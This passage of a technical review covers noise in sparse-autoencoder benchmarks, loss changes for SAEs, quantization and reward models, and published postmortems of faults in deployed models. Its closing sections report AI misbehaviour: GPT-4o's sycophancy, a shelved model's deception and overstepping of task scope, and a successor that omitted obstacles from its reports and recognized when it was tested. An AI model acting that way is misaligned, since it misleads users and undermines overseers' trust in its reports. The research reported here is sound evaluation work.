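These findings weaken the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP account for two of their five wins. Their win on sparse probing is uncertain too, because that measure gave a narrow range of scores in SAEBench. RAVEL was among the steadier measures, though Chanin could not test it on artificial activations. He left absorption out of the audit because it tests for one specific fault.

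Most task measures cannot distinguish between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and examined 34 scores. Only seven showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded chance variation, and four of those measured reconstruction. The average correlation between rankings by different measures was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for a more varied set of SAEs. Mean squared error was the steadiest measure, but that doesn't show that it measures usefulness.

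### How much noise can explain

Random noise lowers a correlation by a predictable amount. If the reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects real differences, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

If reconstruction is measured almost perfectly and its true correlation with usefulness is 0.8, the observed correlation would be 0.4 for a task measure with a reliability of 0.25, and 0.08 for one with a reliability of 0.01. A low correlation among similar SAEs is therefore poor evidence that reconstruction fails to predict usefulness. The formula covers only random noise, so it cannot correct for a measure like SCR that sometimes gives worse SAEs higher scores.

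Noise may explain some of the irregular results that Ghosh and colleagues found on SAEBench. In the ReLU series above, going from 5 million to 500 million tokens changed automated interpretability by 0.009 and SCR by 0.015, both below Chanin's thresholds. Sparse probing improved by 0.049 and RAVEL worsened by 0.016, both above the thresholds. Even these changes could be due to chance, because the thresholds don't account for variation between training runs.

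The near-zero correlations in Gemma-3 1B are harder to explain by noise. SAR reached a correlation of about 0.2 with the same regret scores, so the reliability of those scores must be at least 0.04. At a reliability of 0.04, noise would shrink a correlation fivefold, so FVU's highest correlation, 0.028, would correspond to a true correlation of at most about 0.14. This assumes that FVU is measured accurately and that the errors in SAR and regret are independent. The second assumption is doubtful because both depend on the same test subsets. Leaving the reconstruction error in the activation is a more likely reason for the low correlations.

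The comparison with random mixtures, DeepMind's probe on SAE reconstructions, and the growth of absorption with width don't rely on correlations between noisy scores. Absorption got worse in all seven designs, whereas random noise would have made it worse in some and better in others.

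## Training with the error measured in a different space

If squared error on activations is a poor guide to usefulness, the obvious remedy is to train on something closer to the outcome. Several groups have done this by changing a method's loss and leaving the rest largely as it was. This is closer to a controlled test than comparing many finished models, because the researchers choose what differs. However, they need to judge the result by a measure other than the new loss, because of Goodhart's law.

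### SAEs trained on the model's output

Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs in 2024. Let $f$ be the part of the model that turns an activation $x$ into next-token probabilities, and let $\hat{x}$ be the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. The end-to-end loss is $\mathrm{KL}(f(\hat{x}), f(x))$, sometimes with the usual squared error as a second term. Each training step therefore requires running the original model, running it again with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, and backpropagating through the later layers.

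In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) estimates that training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) end to end quadruples the compute needed for each step. It also prevents stopping the model at the SAE's layer and reusing stored activations for several SAEs, both of which ordinarily save compute. For six SAEs at a middle layer, collecting activations could take up to 48 times as much compute.

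Karvonen asked whether a short final stage would bring most of the benefit. He trained SAEs on squared error for 475 million tokens and then, for the last 25 million, on

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(f(\hat{x}), f(x))\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{KL divergence}}$$

He recomputed $\alpha$ for every batch. This keeps the two terms equal in size, so a sparsity penalty tuned for the old loss still has about the right weight. The final stage removed 20% to 50% of the rise in cross-entropy loss. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time with 40, 80 or 160 active features, but did worse with 20.

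Much simpler corrections also helped. A rank-2 change to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the gain, and a small extra layer after the SAE achieved about 60%. Adding such a layer to an SAE that had already been through the final stage gave almost no further improvement. Training on squared error therefore seems to leave one simple fault that several methods can correct.

Cross-entropy is a weak test because it is nearly what the new loss minimizes. Karvonen also ran SAEBench on fine-tuned copies of the benchmark's own SAEs. ReLU SAEs improved on sparse probing and on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be edited without disturbing related ones. TopK SAEs got worse on RAVEL, and their other changes were small and inconsistent. Some SCR and TPP scores rose and others fell, but Chanin's audit found both metrics unreliable.

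SAEs trained end to end from the start had similar cross-entropy but clearly lower scores on RAVEL and absorption. Karvonen suspects the cause is correlation between neighbouring tokens, which a developer can't shuffle when the loss needs whole texts. However, the SAEs trained on squared error in this comparison used the same unshuffled data, so correlation alone cannot explain the gap. Raising the batch size from 2 to 32 during fine-tuning made no significant difference.

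### The same output by a different route

An SAE trained only to match a model's outputs can do so while misrepresenting how the model computes them. Suppose the later layers use only the sum of two coordinates, which are 3 and 1 in the original activation. A reconstruction of 2 and 2 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero. But a researcher who reads the features would conclude that the two coordinates contribute equally. In a real model, the intermediate layers could also compute something different even though the final probabilities match.

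Karvonen's results are consistent with this. Fine-tuning on KL divergence alone gave almost the same cross-entropy as the combined loss but a much worse squared error, because the SAE had moved its error into directions that don't affect the output. He keeps the squared-error term for this reason, though the end-to-end SAEs that did badly on RAVEL were trained with that term throughout. He also raises the opposite possibility, that their features are more faithful to the model's computation but harder to interpret with current tests. SAEBench cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

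### Adapting the model to the SAE

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) freeze the SAE and change the model using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a product of two thin matrices, $AB$, to each frozen weight matrix. They train only $A$ and $B$, minimizing the KL divergence between the original model and the adapted model with the SAE inserted.

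For published SAEs on Gemma 2 models, 15 million tokens of this training closed 30% to 55% of the gap in cross-entropy. On Gemma-2-2B, the method took 12 hours to reach a loss that an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours to reach. On Llama-3.2-1B, the end-to-end SAE was slower but reached a lower final loss, 2.67 nats against 2.70. With seven SAEs at once in Llama-3.1-8B, the method cut the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats.

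Abilities recovered less than the loss did. Gemma-2-2B scored 49.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Inserting the SAE lowered the score to 44.2%, and adaptation raised it only to 45.8%. In the 9B model, adaptation recovered 1.5 of the 5.8 points lost. Loss also got worse on 37% of tokens. On SAEBench, the sparse probing score rose from 0.732 to 0.760, an increase smaller than Chanin's threshold for a reliable difference on the benchmark's original datasets.

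Chen and colleagues checked whether the adapted model used different internal computations by comparing its activations after the SAE with those of the original model on 500,000 tokens. They found no sign of this, since the adapted model was slightly closer to the original than the unadapted one was. However, their SAE was trained on squared error and stayed frozen, which limits how far the activations can drift. The result therefore doesn't rule out different computations when SAEs are trained on outputs alone. An average distance could also miss a change in a few important directions.

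Adapting only the layer just after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all later layers. That layer probably learns to correct the SAE's typical errors, which improves prediction without changing the SAE's features. Adaptation also changes the model that researchers are trying to explain. Fine-tuning the SAE instead leaves the model unchanged, and in Karvonen's comparison it did slightly better than adapting the whole model.

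### A quantization loss with a safety term

Most quantization methods minimize the squared error in each layer's output, which gives no special weight to refusals. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss term that uses the pretrained model the chat model started from. That pretrained model has had no safety training, and the term is meant to stop rounding errors from pushing the chat model back toward it.

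Their method rewrites each layer as $WX = (WT)(T^{-1}X)$ before rounding. At full precision the matrix $T$ changes nothing, but a good choice makes the numbers easier to round to 4 bits. The loss trains only these transformations:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quant}}\big)_{S_{\text{top}}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quant}}\big)_{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

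$S_{\text{top}}$ contains the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probabilities, and $S_{\text{diff}}$ contains the 500 on which the chat and pretrained models differ most. The probabilities are rescaled to sum to one within each set. The training text is 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so the loss uses no safety data.

Wee and colleagues compared four losses within the same framework on Llama 3.1 8B, with 4-bit weights and activations. SafetyBench is a set of multiple-choice questions about safety.

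| Loss | Squared output error | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | SafetyBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.437 | 8.37 | 62.2 | 57.2 |
| KL, all tokens | 0.449 | 8.28 | 62.3 | 58.0 |
| KL, top tokens only | 0.457 | 8.29 | 62.8 | 57.5 |
| Contrastive | 0.456 | 8.41 | 62.7 | 60.1 |
| Original chat model | – | 7.23 | 68.3 | 62.6 |

Replacing squared error with KL divergence barely changed the safety score. Adding the contrastive term to the version with top tokens only raised the score by 2.6 points and slightly raised perplexity. This is the cleanest comparison of losses among the quantization studies, but the size of the gain is doubtful because Wee and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.75$ as the best trade-off based on SafetyBench scores for this same model. The other four values of $\alpha$ they tried gave gains of only 0.6 to 1.5 points. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the method beat the best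 competing method by 0.8 points on Llama 2 7B and 0.3 on Qwen2 7B, but average accuracy on general tasks fell by 1.1 points on Llama 2 7B.

The loss also does not aim at a faithful copy. Over the full vocabulary, and apart from a constant, it equals

$$-\sum_v \big(p_{\text{chat}}(v) - \alpha\,p_{\text{pre}}(v)\big)\log p_{\text{quant}}(v)$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the chat model refuses with probability 0.90 and the pretrained model with 0.85. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss is lowest when the quantized model refuses with probability 0.95, more often than the chat model does. If the pretrained model instead refuses with probability 0.40, the coefficient for complying is negative, and the loss keeps falling as the quantized model's chance of complying goes to zero. By this calculation, the full-vocabulary loss with $\alpha = 1$ has no minimum unless the chat and pretrained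 models are identical, although Wee and colleagues state that its minimum is where the quantized model matches the chat model. When they tested that version, perplexity rose to about 69,000. Restricting the second term to $S_{\text{diff}}$ kept training stable.

SafetyBench tests whether a model recognizes the safe answer to a multiple-choice question, but doesn't measure whether it refuses harmful requests. Wee and colleagues also attacked Qwen2 7B with requests from AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions. Their method again gave the most resistance, so the benefit extends beyond multiple-choice questions.

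### Repairing refusals after quantization

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, leave the quantization method alone and repair its result. For each prompt $x$, the original model writes an answer $y_w$ and the quantized model writes $y_l$. They then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The original's answer always counts as preferred:

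$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the quantized model before the repair, $\pi$ the model during it, $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $\beta$ a constant. The update changes only the 60% of weights with the highest importance scores. A weight's score is its size multiplied by the gradient of the loss on the repair data.

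The main outcome was the attack success rate, the share of AdvBench requests that the model answers harmfully. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 0.3% at full precision, between 17% and 42% after three kinds of 4-bit quantization, and 1.8% after the repair. The prompts for this repair came from UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations, so the loss was computed on quite different data from the test. Two other versions of the repair used data drawn partly from AdvBench and had higher rates, around 14%, so overlap with the test does not explain the best result.

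Harmless prompts can restore refusals, probably for the same reason that subliminal learning works, since the quantized model is a rounded copy of the original. The repaired model scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, compared with 6.65 for the original, so some of the improvement probably came from extra training on conversations rather than from restoring the original's behavior.

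Choosing which weights to update mostly saved time. Updating all of them took 2.1 GPU-hours and gave an attack success rate of 1.6%, while updating the selected 60% took 1.2 GPU-hours and gave a rate of 1.8%. Updating only 20% left the rate at 13.9%.

### Protecting selected weights

In Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, the new loss trains nothing. It only decides which weights to leave unrounded. The safety score of a weight $\theta$ is

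$$I_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \beta\, I_{\text{gen}}(\theta)$$

where each $I$ is the average squared gradient of a cross-entropy loss, on AdvBench for safety and on ordinary instructions for general ability. A similar fairness score uses the gap between the losses on stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. Al Hakim and colleagues add the two scores, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits, and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

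They tested safety on collections other than the one used for scoring, including MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. The table shows the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's replies that were safe.

| Language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |

The Korean and Arabic results are better than the paper's account of preserved weights can explain. Leaving a weight unrounded keeps it as it was, so this should at best restore the original model's behaviour. But in Korean, the protected model gave safe replies more than four times as often as the original, so something else must have changed. Q-resafe includes a similar variant that keeps important weights at 16 bits, and its results look more like preservation. Under an attack that varies the sampling settings,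 the highest attack success rate for 4-bit AWQ was 42.4%. With the same setting, the rate was 25.0% for the protected model and 25.1% for the original.

Protected weights also take up memory. Keeping 60% of weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 takes an average of 11.2 bits per weight, 2.8 times as much as plain 4-bit AWQ. A developer with that much memory could instead use an 8-bit copy, which Al Hakim and colleagues tested separately and found close to the original on most measures. Protecting 20% of the weights takes an average of only 6.4 bits. On Llama 3.1 8B this still reduced harmful replies, but accuracy on SafetyBench fell to 73.8%, below the 75.9% of plain AWQ.

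They also compared their score with the one from Q-resafe, using each to protect the same share of weights. Their score did better on fairness and on one set of harmful requests, but worse on another set. The comparison left out Q-resafe's training step, which produces most of that method's effect.

None of the three quantization studies tested models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a quantized model that had simply become more reluctant to answer would have scored well on all their refusal tests. Kaya found this in a 4-bit copy of Llama.

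### Reweighting preference data toward the current policy

For reward models, the loss can stay in the same space while its inputs change. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the preference pairs written by the starting policy and multiply each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

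where $\pi_1$ is the starting policy, $\pi_i$ the current one, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ the preferred and rejected answers. On average this gives the loss that new pairs from the current policy would give, with no new labels. The method trains the policy for 100,000 samples, retrains the reward model with the new weights, and repeats. The KL penalty then measures distance from the latest policy instead of the starting one, since that is where the new reward model should be accurate.

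Reweighting has the same difficulty that underlies the coverage bound. If the current policy gives both answers 148 times as often as before, the pair's weight is about 22,000, and a few such pairs dominate the loss. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. In their language model experiments they therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 22,000 into 1.01. They also use a mixture of the old and new policies in the denominator, which limits large weights further and leaves almost no reweighting.

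The complete method worked well. On a summarization task, a larger reward model stood in for human judgment, both labelling the training pairs and grading the results. Policies based on Pythia 1B beat the reference summary 62.9% of the time with ordinary PPO and 73.6% with three rounds of the method. But a test of the separate parts, run once each, suggests that most of the gain has little to do with the reward model:

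| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with the new KL reference only | 67.5 |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6 |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7 |

Changing the KL reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained in two rounds. The remaining 1.1 points are smaller than the variation of two to three points between random seeds in the main experiment. The best evidence for reweighting itself comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights. Ordinary PPO stagnated, but with the corrected reward model the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

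### Distillation on the student's own outputs

On-policy distillation also changes the inputs, by comparing teacher and student on the student's own replies. Suppose a teacher opens 1% of its replies to harmful requests with a compliant phrase and a student does so 20% of the time. Across 1,000 such requests, the teacher's replies would contain about 10 examples of how to continue after a compliant opening, while the student's replies would give the teacher about 200 chances to correct the student.

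The correction is only as good as the teacher's behaviour in those positions. A teacher that almost never starts to comply may still continue a compliant opening written by someone else, as the original Qwen2.5-3B sometimes did in Kaya's tests. A student trained to match that teacher's probabilities would learn to do the same. Tang and Yen's experiments showed that the method also doesn't filter out unwanted traits.

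Q-resafe offers indirect evidence that using a student's own outputs in training helps with refusals. The quantized model is in effect a student of the original. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO, which also uses the quantized model's answers as examples to avoid. The attack success rate was 26.9% after fine-tuning and 2.4% after DPO for a model quantized with QLoRA, and 12.4% and 1.5% for one quantized with LLM-QAT. The two losses also differ in form, so the student's answers may not explain the whole difference. The quantized model also wrote its answers once, before training, whereas on-policy distillation collects new ones as the student changes.

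### Costs and missing comparisons

Apart from full end-to-end training, most of these changes add little computation. What they require instead is access to particular models or data.

| Change | Extra computation | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAE | Up to 48 times the cost of collecting activations | Whole texts, unshuffled |
| KL fine-tuning of an SAE | Final 25 million tokens only | Whole texts, unshuffled |
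| Adapting the model to an SAE | 15 million tokens for Gemma 2 | A modified model |
| Contrastive quantization | 26 GPU-minutes instead of 22 | The pretrained model |
| Q-resafe | 1.2 GPU-hours | Answers from the original model |
| Critical weight protection | Gradients on 128 examples per dataset | Harmful requests, 2.8 times the memory |
| Reweighted reward model | Retraining in every round | Starting policy's probabilities |
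| On-policy distillation | New student text throughout training | Teacher's probabilities on that text |

When training takes little compute, developers can easily try many settings, which raises the risk of fitting those settings to the outcome test. The choice of $\alpha$ in the contrastive loss shows how this can happen even when the training text contains no safety examples. A developer can guard against it by choosing settings on one set of requests and reporting results on another, with harmless requests included. For reward models, the equivalent safeguard is to use a judge that did not label the training data. When Ackermann and colleagues replaced the large reward model with GPT-4.1 nano, the win rate still rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%, but one model again supplied both the labels and the grades.

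Nobody has compared the quantization methods (the contrastive loss, the DPO repair and protected weights) on one model with equal memory. Two groups used Llama-2-7B-Chat, but Wee and colleagues rounded activations as well as weights and scored multiple-choice answers, while the Q-resafe group rounded only weights and counted harmful replies. The reward-model work lacks a baseline that uses new preference labels on the current policy's answers, which reweighting is meant to replace. Ackermann and colleagues did test a published method that gives new answers artificial labels, but on summarization with Pythia 1B it scored 57.1%, against 62.9% for ordinary PPO.

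## Errors found in deployed models

Users choose what to ask a deployed model, and they sometimes notice faults that the developer's tests missed. A few companies have published accounts of these faults, including what they had checked beforehand and what they changed afterwards. These accounts are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Companies mostly write them after users complain, so harmless errors seldom appear. Companies also tend to release several changes within days of one another, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of each.

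### A GPT-4o update that test users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's measurements had given little warning of the model's sycophancy. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model said that this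 one's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their impression against the favourable results, and it launched the model.

Two days of early use and user feedback made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

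OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early explanation, the company said it believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. It didn't report how much each change contributed. The case differs from ordinary over-optimization, in which the reward stays fixed, because OpenAI changed the reward itself.

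OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn good ratings from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and it also used that feedback as one of the metrics in the A/B test. A favourable result was therefore weak evidence that the ratings were a good target.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some updates early.

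### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models.

The earliest bug began on August 5 and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made it far more common. It affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31 (InfoQ, 2025). About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the errors clustered in particular conversations.

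A fault like this is hard to see in an average over all requests. If a misrouted request were 20 percentage points less likely to get a good answer, the overall share of good answers would have dropped by only 0.16 points in early August, and by 3.2 points in the worst hour.

Another fault, introduced on August 25, was a misconfiguration of Google's TPU chips, one of three kinds of hardware that run Claude. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English replies.

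The remaining fault was a mismatch in numerical precision that sometimes excluded the most probable token from selection. Claude uses top-p sampling, which draws each token from only as many of the most probable tokens as are needed to reach a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. The model computes the probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16. The TPU's processors work natively in 32 bits, so the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, may convert some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore use slightly different numbers and disagree.

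Mixing 32-bit and 16-bit precision can remove the most probable token. In a hypothetical example, one operation computes the highest token probability as 0.4010 at 32 bits. The next operation keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it reads a 16-bit copy of the probabilities. Neighbouring bf16 values near 0.4 are about 0.002 apart, so the same token is rounded to 0.4004 in that copy and falls below the threshold.

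In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround after noticing that tokens occasionally disappeared at temperature zero. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug that it had been hiding in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. Exact sorting is slow because a large model's vocabulary is spread over many chips. The approximate version was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

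This fault occurred after the model had computed its probabilities. A KL divergence calculated from those probabilities could be zero while the system was choosing the wrong words. The forward KL calculated from the distribution the system actually sampled would be infinite whenever the system could not select a token the model favoured.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not show the decline that users reported. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that grades only the final answer would count such a reply as correct, although a user would see the stray word. With the precision fault, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether a debugging tool was switched on. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The three faults also produced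 different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with an exact version and moved more operations to 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also built evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, added checks for unexpected characters, and began running quality tests continuously on production systems, where routing faults can appear.

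### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode occurred the following spring despite better evaluations. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed a month of complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The company had intended each change to save time or reduce the amount of text. The service that developers call directly was unaffected.

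| Change | In effect (2026) | What testing had found | What happened in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits | Users said Claude Code felt less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Passed code review, automated tests and staff use | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
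| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | No decline over several weeks | Coding quality fell |

In the case of reasoning effort, the tests had detected a loss of quality. Anthropic and its users disagreed about how much that loss mattered, and a more accurate test would not have settled the question.

The tests for the second change missed a bug because they did not include a long pause followed by several more turns. Claude Code was supposed to clear its old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude went on working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Two unrelated experiments inside the company also hid the bug, and finding the cause took more than a week.

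The length limits were 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is closer to a controlled test than anything else in these accounts. A drop in one of many evaluations could be chance, though the agreement between two models makes that less likely.

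Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt. It also promised to gradually release changes that might reduce quality, and said that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code.

### The same weights from different providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model and sell access to it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open model Kimi K2, kept hearing that the model's tool calls were less reliable with some of these companies. A tool call is a structured request from the model to another program, such as a search engine.

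Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and measures two things. Schema accuracy is the share of a provider's tool calls that follow the required format. Trigger similarity measures whether the provider's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service does:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of requests on which both the provider's copy and Moonshot's call a tool, $FP$ is the number on which only the provider's does, and $FN$ is the number on which only Moonshot's does. The table shows some of the results from November 15, 2025, for the September version of Kimi K2.

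| Provider | Tool calls | Trigger similarity (%) | Schema accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | reference | 100 |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | at least 80 | 100 |
| Chutes | 1,271 | at least 80 | 96.7 |
| Together | 1,266 | at least 80 | 72.0 |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5 | 100 |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6 | 84.5 |

A copy can do well on either measure and badly on the other. Every call from Groq's copy was valid, but the figures imply that it missed about 470 of Moonshot's 1,274 calls and made about 240 that Moonshot's model did not. Together's copy called tools on mostly the same requests as Moonshot's, but more than a quarter of its calls did not follow the required format.

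Schema accuracy is also easier to repair. Moonshot AI advises providers to use guided encoding, which stops the model from producing any token that would break the format. That can make every call valid without improving the model's decision about when to call a tool.

Trigger similarity can be well below 100% even between runs of the same service, because the models sample their answers at random. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers, repeated runs of Moonshot's own service scored only 76% on average. If each run makes about 1,958 tool calls, as the reference run did, a score of 76% means that two runs disagree on roughly 940 of the 4,000 requests. Moonshot therefore accepts any provider above 73%. A provider that called a tool on every request would still score about 66%, so even very inaccurate providers can score close to the threshold. Chutes scored 68.1% for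 this model. It made 3,657 calls, including nearly all the calls that Moonshot's service made and about 1,750 more.

These results don't show that rounding caused the differences, and Moonshot did not say that it did. It advised providers on software versions, the naming of earlier tool calls, and guided encoding. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, vLLM's report on getting Kimi K2 to work properly with its serving software, recommends copies of the model with updated chat templates. Moonshot, which also sells access to Kimi, treats its own service's results as correct, so a low score means only that a provider's results differ from Moonshot's.

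In April 2026 Moonshot AI expanded the comparison. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported to incorrect decoding settings, such as the sampling temperature. Moonshot responded by enforcing the correct settings in its own service, but further tests still showed widespread differences between other providers and the official service. The expanded comparison checks the settings first and then tests image processing, tool calls, coding and long mathematical answers. The long answers are meant to expose damage from quantization and faults in the key–value cache, which Moonshot expects short tests to miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

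### Alignment tests that stopped a release

OpenAI found problems with GPT-6.1 Astra in its own tests before a planned release in October 2026, and on September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorized scope of a task and one on reporting the actions taken, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

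The only public evidence here is remarks to the press, which is much less than in the other cases. The remarks are consistent with the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update. In 2025 the company had used its deception tests mainly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a launch.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment evaluations. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work, and it showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test could pass the evaluations and still mislead its users.
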